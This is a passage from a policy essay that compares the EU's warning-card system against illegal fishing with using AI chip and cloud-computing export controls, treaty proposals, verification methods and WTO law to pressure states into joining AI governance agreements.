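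On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The department also objected to the burden on companies and to the diplomatic tension with countries in the second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

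The tension was a predictable result of ranking so many countries publicly. American companies would also have lost sales under the rule. Trump was visiting the Middle East when his administration withdrew it, and within hours Nvidia and AMD announced major deals to supply Saudi Arabia. His officials planned to negotiate access with each country separately. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, promised to share American technology with "trusted foreign countries", according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

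### Eighteen months without a general replacement

BIS promised a replacement but for more than a year issued only guidance and narrower rules. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced automatic refusal of licences for certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Chinese recipients had to screen their own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Washington was now willing to consider sales of some AI chips to China, although it had pressed G42 to abandon Chinese suppliers.

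The Commerce Department also drafted a global system based on the size of each project. Tom's Hardware described three levels:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get faster approval.
- Operators of medium-sized projects would need prior authorisation, would have to disclose how they used the chips and would have to admit US inspectors.
- For clusters of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would give Washington security assurances, and the operator would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

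The government withdrew the draft in March 2026 without explanation. An official told Reuters that it had never gone beyond an early stage. The inspections would have let BIS gather direct evidence of how foreign operators used their chips instead of relying mostly on reports from exporters and partners.

### Control over rented computing power

A company can rent time on a chip over a network instead of buying one. For years BIS advised that this service was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in a third country.

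BIS moved to close this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. The restricted companies are those with headquarters or a parent company in Macau, China or 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between linked data centres.

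The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that was serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Exporters must ask a data centre's operator how it checks its customers. If the operator will not answer, BIS presumes the exporter knows about the prohibited use. BIS exempted computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do.

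The UAE keeps its special treatment under the new rule, under which most buyers need a licence and approved ones are exempt, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But the July approval does not override controls on how a buyer uses the chips, so G42 and Core42 can buy chips freely but apparently need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This is the most specific limit on their cloud customers in the published terms.

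BIS also began to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS, according to National Law Review. The Commerce Department intends to look for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports from them.

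These provisions resemble the EU's cards more than the UAE deal does. They put pressure on governments that fail to control companies within their borders, and a government could earn better treatment by enforcing controls. However, the standard governments must meet is American export policy, whereas the European Commission could point to duties under the law of the sea. Malaysia has no comparable international duty to stop a Chinese company from renting chips.

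The rule may also lack a firm legal basis. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule. BIS also said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

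The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

Nvidia has told customers that it will no longer sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties are seeking stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

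## How a threat to withhold chips or cloud services differs from a seafood ban

No agreement yet makes access to AI chips or cloud services depend on joining it. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, which differ in what a state must do to join and what it loses by staying out.

### Proposals to deny chips to outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to the EU's cards. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its laws met the organisation's minimum standards and its regulators could enforce them. One possible standard would require governments to license any company that trains a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Certified countries could refuse to import products that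 rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members, and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Their main tool would be export controls on AI chips, which they could extend to large amounts of cloud computing. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

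The strictest version is a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban most training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Trager and colleagues would require only a licence for runs of that size, so a government would give up much more by joining the stricter treaty (C in the condition for reform).

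Under the draft, members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse sales to non-members. Members would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities open to inspectors. Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member states, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

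Work from 2026 seems to have focused on enforcement technology rather than new terms for outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys earlier proposals, including one for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and finds that they are still concepts or in early negotiation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses chip tracking, inspections and export controls only for technical feasibility.

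Governments have agreed to much less than the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Donald Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

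### Refusing to sell instead of refusing to buy

An EU seafood ban threatens a country's income from fish but does not stop its vessels from fishing. A seller of chips threatens to withhold something a country needs to build an AI industry, and a state without enough chips cannot train a large model. Denying chips can therefore reduce the danger even if the state never joins the agreement.

A sender that threatens to withhold chips may want both to recruit the target and to hold it back, and these aims can conflict. To recruit the target, the sender must be ready to sell it chips once it complies, but a sender that mainly wants to hold the target back has little reason to sell at all. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States help the UAE and Saudi Arabia build data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the American lead in computing power. A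 government that reads such advice may doubt that full compliance would bring full access.

Export licensing makes refusal the default, so if an agreement had a standing rule against sales to non-members, they would have little doubt that they would be denied chips or cloud services. But the rule would also hurt the country withholding them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that strict controls cut American technology companies off from large foreign markets.

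Chips also create an opportunity to cheat that fish does not:

1. A state joins the agreement and admits inspectors.
2. It buys large numbers of chips, which members normally approve.
3. It withdraws and sends the inspectors home.
4. It keeps using the chips for several years.

A carded country cannot stop complying and keep selling seafood to the EU, because the EU can refuse its next consignment. O'Keefe sees a danger that members might leave after receiving shared computing power or model weights. Scher and colleagues would let members limit the world's annual chip production, and would require American and Chinese consent before anyone transfers chip-making equipment. They are stricter about equipment because a state could use it to make chips for many years after withdrawing.

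### New duties and national security

The law of the sea already bound Thailand when the Commission warned it, but no treaty limits the size of the AI models a country may train. Anyone who threatened to withhold chips or cloud services would therefore be asking the target country to accept a new rule, and that country could reply that it had broken no existing one.

The content of AI safety standards is also an open question, as O'Keefe acknowledges, partly because researchers don't know how to solve every safety problem. Thailand could act on the demand to track its vessels because tracking devices were well understood. A government would have a much less clear idea of how to meet a demand to make advanced AI safe, although a limit on FLOP or a duty to admit inspectors could be as specific as the fishing demands.

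New standards can still spread under pressure. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, issues recommendations against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's finding that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the rise in compliance does not prove that money laundering fell. Similarly, the Commission's decision to lift a card does not prove that illegal fishing fell.

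The larger difference is that governments believe more is at stake with AI. Fishing reform threatened the income of boat owners, who could lobby a minister, but limits on AI could affect a country's armed forces and its position against rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the most powerful states to join only if membership serves their security and economic interests.

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal, so governments would give up less by complying. A government could then accept civilian limits while its armed forces trained models of any size. O'Keefe's proposal has a related problem. He thinks states will find it harder to accept limits on their own AI projects than to regulate private companies.

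### Other suppliers and open models

A Thai exporter who lost European customers could look for buyers elsewhere in Asia, but a state that cannot buy American chips must find another maker, and very few companies can make chips of similar quality. In the short term, a state that threatens to withhold chips therefore has more market power than the EU has over fish.

That advantage may shrink once the sender uses it, because the threat gives targets a reason to buy from rival suppliers such as Huawei or to finance their own. O'Keefe notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. A target that controls minerals used in chip production could also retaliate by withholding them.

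Members of an agreement can reduce this problem by acting together. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" policy, under which one member does not supply what another has refused. Trager and colleagues also propose making trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept selling chips to outsiders would lose its own access. The EU has no such leverage over Japan or China when they buy fish that it has banned. But joint action depends on the largest members, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one important market left, others could follow.

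Fishing has no close parallel to open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download. A state that loses access to a foreign company's models can still run an open-weight one on chips it already has. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They would instead limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, since large improvements still need many chips.

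No rival organisation offered carded countries a way into the European fish market, but countries threatened with the loss of chips or cloud services may also have another agreement to join. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, offers broad membership and emphasises access and development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this approach with clubs that select members by shared values or capabilities. Many states may prefer an organisation that requires less of them, although its rules will then be weaker.

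### Tracking a vessel and checking a chip

A vessel's location is often enough to reveal an offence, such as fishing in a closed area. A chip's location reveals little about its use, because the same chip can run a permitted medical model and train a prohibited model on the same day.

Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips are computing. The draft treaty's methods include cameras, on-site inspectors, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared task to see whether they get the same result. More automatic methods, such as chips that meter their own use or produce cryptographic proof of what they trained, do not yet work well enough for a treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and colleagues think secure versions could take another two to five years to develop.

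Large data centres are easier to find than fishing boats. Scher and colleagues say that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Vietnam, by comparison, has to watch more than 27,000 large fishing vessels that move every day.

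The draft treaty sets its limit on unmonitored chips low enough to make secret training slow. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. This safeguard weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for 45 months, the time Thailand needed to clear its card, 16 chips could do work that would have needed about 1,000 at the start. This is one reason the draft also restricts research, which fishing agreements don't need to do.

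### Smuggling and foreign subsidiaries

A vessel owner can legally reflag a ship to avoid a seafood ban. Someone who wants chips for an excluded state can use a trader in a permitted country, who orders servers, names a false end user and ships them on. This is a crime in the exporting country and exposes everyone involved to punishment, so where officials enforce the law, it should be less common than reflagging. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless described chip smuggling to China as large-scale in 2025.

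Getting one shipment across the border is worth more to a chip smuggler than to a fish exporter. A smuggled server can work for years, but each consignment of fish must pass a new border check, where the EU can stop it.

Chips are easier to trace in other ways. Each can carry a unique number, whereas an inspector cannot tell by looking at a frozen fillet which vessel caught it. Trager and colleagues recommend an ownership registry based on such numbers. Under the draft treaty, members would track every chip from the factory to its data centre and give 14 days' notice before moving it, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, which would stop an owner from reporting smuggled chips as scrap. Starting to track chips at the factory is practical because few factories make advanced ones.

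A company from an excluded state can avoid the need for smuggling by setting up a subsidiary in a member state, buying or renting chips there, training a model and sending the weights home over the internet. Controls can block this if they are based on a company's parent as well as its address, as American rules already are. Officials then have to know who owns the company, which the EU has also had trouble establishing for fishing vessels. Hidden ownership may be harder to exploit in AI, because a large training run needs a data centre that officials can find even when they can't identify its owner.

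### Chips and cloud services

A refusal to sell chips affects only future deliveries. A state that has just filled its data centres may feel little effect for two or three years, until its chips become outdated. A threat is therefore much stronger if it is made before the state has built up a stock.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer within hours and restore service just as quickly. It could first refuse new customers, then limit existing customers' computing power, and cut off the state only if it still did not act. The provider also has some information about how customers use its chips, while a chip seller may learn nothing after delivery. In these respects, cloud access is more like access to the European fish market, which the EU can withdraw and restore.

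Cloud access also largely solves the problem of states that join, buy chips and leave, because the provider keeps the hardware. Members could first rent computing power to a hesitant state, then sell it chips after several years of compliance.

The weakness is that governments can foresee this dependence. A country that fears suspension may insist on owning its data centres even if renting is cheaper. CNAS suggests giving partner countries access to useful AI applications to reduce their demand for their own advanced computing power. That may work for a government that mainly wants better public services, but not for one that wants control.

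Suspending cloud services can also harm people who have no influence over the dispute, because hospitals, banks and schools may depend on the same services as an AI developer. The EU can limit a ban to one species or stock. A cloud provider could similarly suspend large training runs and leave everyday services on, but only if it can tell the two apart.

Future chips might be almost as easy to suspend after delivery as cloud services. Scher and colleagues include remote deactivation among their methods, which would let the United States and China disable chips if they could no longer verify compliance. A buyer would have good reason to refuse such chips if a rival power could disable them.

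### How far AI could advance in 45 months

Fish stocks and fishing methods change slowly enough for a warning as long as Thailand's to remain useful. AI has been changing much faster.

A common measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, an American AI developer, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The calculation for Thailand's 45 months is:

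45 ÷ 4 ≈ 11 doublings, and 2^11 = 2,048

If the trend held and a system could do a one-hour task when the warning arrived, its successors could do tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, by the time the warning ended. Even by the first six-month deadline, the length of tasks they could do would have grown nearly threefold, or one and a half doublings.

The trend may not hold. METR, the organisation behind the measure, put the doubling time over 2019–2025 at about seven months. At that rate, the measure would double just over six times in 45 months, increasing about 86-fold. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot yet measure most of the range in this example. The measure tracks the world's best systems, and a country under warning may be years behind them.

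Even at the slower rate, a warning as long as Thailand's would be risky if the target was training advanced models. Those making the threat could demand a quick freeze on large training runs and allow more time for new laws and a regulator, though the EU did not ask Thailand to stop fishing while it reformed. A freeze would impose much of the burden at once, before the target had gained anything from joining.

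### Two invented states

The condition for reform, p × L + R > C, also applies to a state deciding whether to join an AI agreement. L is now the value of the foreign chips the state would lose, minus what it could replace. R is other harm from staying outside, such as making investors nervous, and C is what the state gives up by joining. All numbers in this table are illustrative, and money is in billions of dollars a year.

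| | State A, dependent on foreign chips | State B, with its own supply |
|---|---|---|
| Value of foreign chips | 10 | 10 |
| Share it can replace | 10% | 80% |
| Loss if cut off (L) | 9 | 2 |
| Other harm from staying outside (R) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of joining (C) | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of being cut off (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Expected cost of staying outside | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Decision | Joins | Stays outside |

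State A joins if it thinks its chance of losing chips is above about 17%. State B stays outside even if it is certain to lose them, because what it loses by staying outside then rises only to 2.5. Making the threat more credible therefore won't get State B to join unless something else changes.

State B might lose less by joining if the agreement also binds its rivals. Suppose its main objection is that they would get ahead, and binding them reduces C from 6 to 2. State B then joins if a cut-off is certain. If members also offer benefits worth 1, it joins even when the chance of a cut-off is only 30%, since 1.1 + 1 exceeds 2. For a state with its own supply, mutual limits and shared benefits can therefore matter more than the threat.

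State A's position can also change. If it invests in local chips and can replace 60% of foreign supply, L falls to 4 and the expected loss from staying outside falls to 1.7, so it no longer joins. If it instead comes to see AI as vital to its defence and C rises to 4, the original threat also fails. So a chip threat may work on a state for a few years and then stop working, even if the sender never weakens it.

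### World trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, prohibits most bans on imports and exports. A World Trade Organization (WTO) member that wants to ban fish imports or chip exports must rely on an exception.

For fish, the relevant exceptions are in Article XX. It allows a government to take measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, if it also restricts its own producers or consumers, and measures necessary to protect life or health. The government may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions or use the measure as disguised protection. The EU's uneven penalties for its own fleets could therefore weaken its legal defence as well as its reputation.

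The leading case, *US–Shrimp*, concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the crew had used turtle-safe nets. It had also negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants, and had given some countries three years to adapt and others only four months.

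The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. A government may therefore make access to its market depend on another country's conservation policy if it allows for local conditions, gives that country a fair hearing and makes a genuine effort to negotiate. The EU's warnings, talks and individual action plans fit these requirements fairly well.

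No country appears to have challenged the cards at the WTO. The closest dispute concerned a separate EU ban on herring and mackerel from the Faroe Islands, which had set their own herring quota after a disagreement over shares. Denmark complained on the islands' behalf in 2013, and the two sides settled in 2014 without a ruling.

An import ban on AI products from uncertified countries would raise similar questions. Trager and colleagues expect it to qualify under Article XX or the rules on technical standards. They note that it may have to pass a necessity test, which weighs the importance of the goal, the measure's contribution to it, the restriction on trade and any reasonable alternatives. They think agreed international standards would help a ban pass this test. This is plausible, but the *US–Shrimp* ruling suggests that exporting countries would also need a fair chance to meet those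 standards in their own way.

A government that refuses to sell chips would more likely rely on Article XXI, the security exception. This lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including when the trade supplies a military or during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides when the exception applies.

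WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 case over Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade, a panel ruled that it could judge whether an emergency existed, but it gave Russia wide discretion over how to respond and accepted its defence. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' claim that security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs, because they found no emergency of the required kind.

Under these rulings, a chip ban on a military rival is easier to justify than one on a peaceful state that has declined to sign a treaty. The country imposing the ban could argue that chips in the peaceful state might reach a foreign army, or that advanced AI is itself an emergency. No panel has decided either point. A binding decision by the UN Security Council would give firmer grounds, because Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. Cloud access falls under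 the separate agreement on trade in services, which has a similar security exception.

In December 2022, China took the first step in a WTO dispute over American chip export controls by requesting consultations. More than two years later, no panel had begun to hear the case. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to decide cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the result by appealing. WTO law is therefore unlikely to stop a powerful country from withholding chips or cloud services, although a weak legal case would make it harder to persuade other countries to join in.

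### Arguments for and against the comparison

The case for applying the fishing record to AI starts with the Commission's method, which combines early warnings, specific demands, expert help and a way for countries to regain good standing. The method isn't specific to fishing, and aviation already uses something similar. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries enforce international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties linked to trade are more likely to achieve their aims.

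An AI agreement could copy much of the EU's method. Members could suspend part of a country's cloud access as a first warning, name the missing laws or inspections, and restore access once these are in place. The certification body could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do so, as Trager and colleagues suggest. This would help countries like Comoros, which had neither the laws nor the systems to control its fleet.

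But technical help is riskier in AI. Commission officials could explain port inspections to Thailand without helping anyone fish illegally, but an expert who explains how to test a dangerous model may have to reveal how developers built it. Trager and colleagues think many tests can avoid revealing this, and would leave inspections to national regulators so that less information crosses borders. National inspections protect secrets but make it easier for a government to cover for its own companies, as South Korea once did for its fishing fleet.

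The case against depends on how many states an agreement needs. Each fishing reform had some value even though Cambodia and Comoros held out. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, an agreement fails if it misses one capable developer, even if most states join. The states most able to hold out have their own chips and strong armed forces, and the EU has never issued a card to China, the most powerful fishing country.

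Supporters can reply that very few states could build such a system soon. If the United States and China led the agreement, the sender would not have to coerce either of them. Most of the remaining states would resemble State A, and those that refused to join would still lack chips. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to attract nearly all other states.

This reply doesn't explain the hardest step, how the United States and China would agree. The fishing cases offer little evidence on that, because the EU set its rules alone and then pressed mostly less powerful countries. The reply is even weaker for an alliance that starts without China, since China could supply some of the states that the alliance cuts off. O'Keefe leaves open whether his agreement should admit non-democracies.
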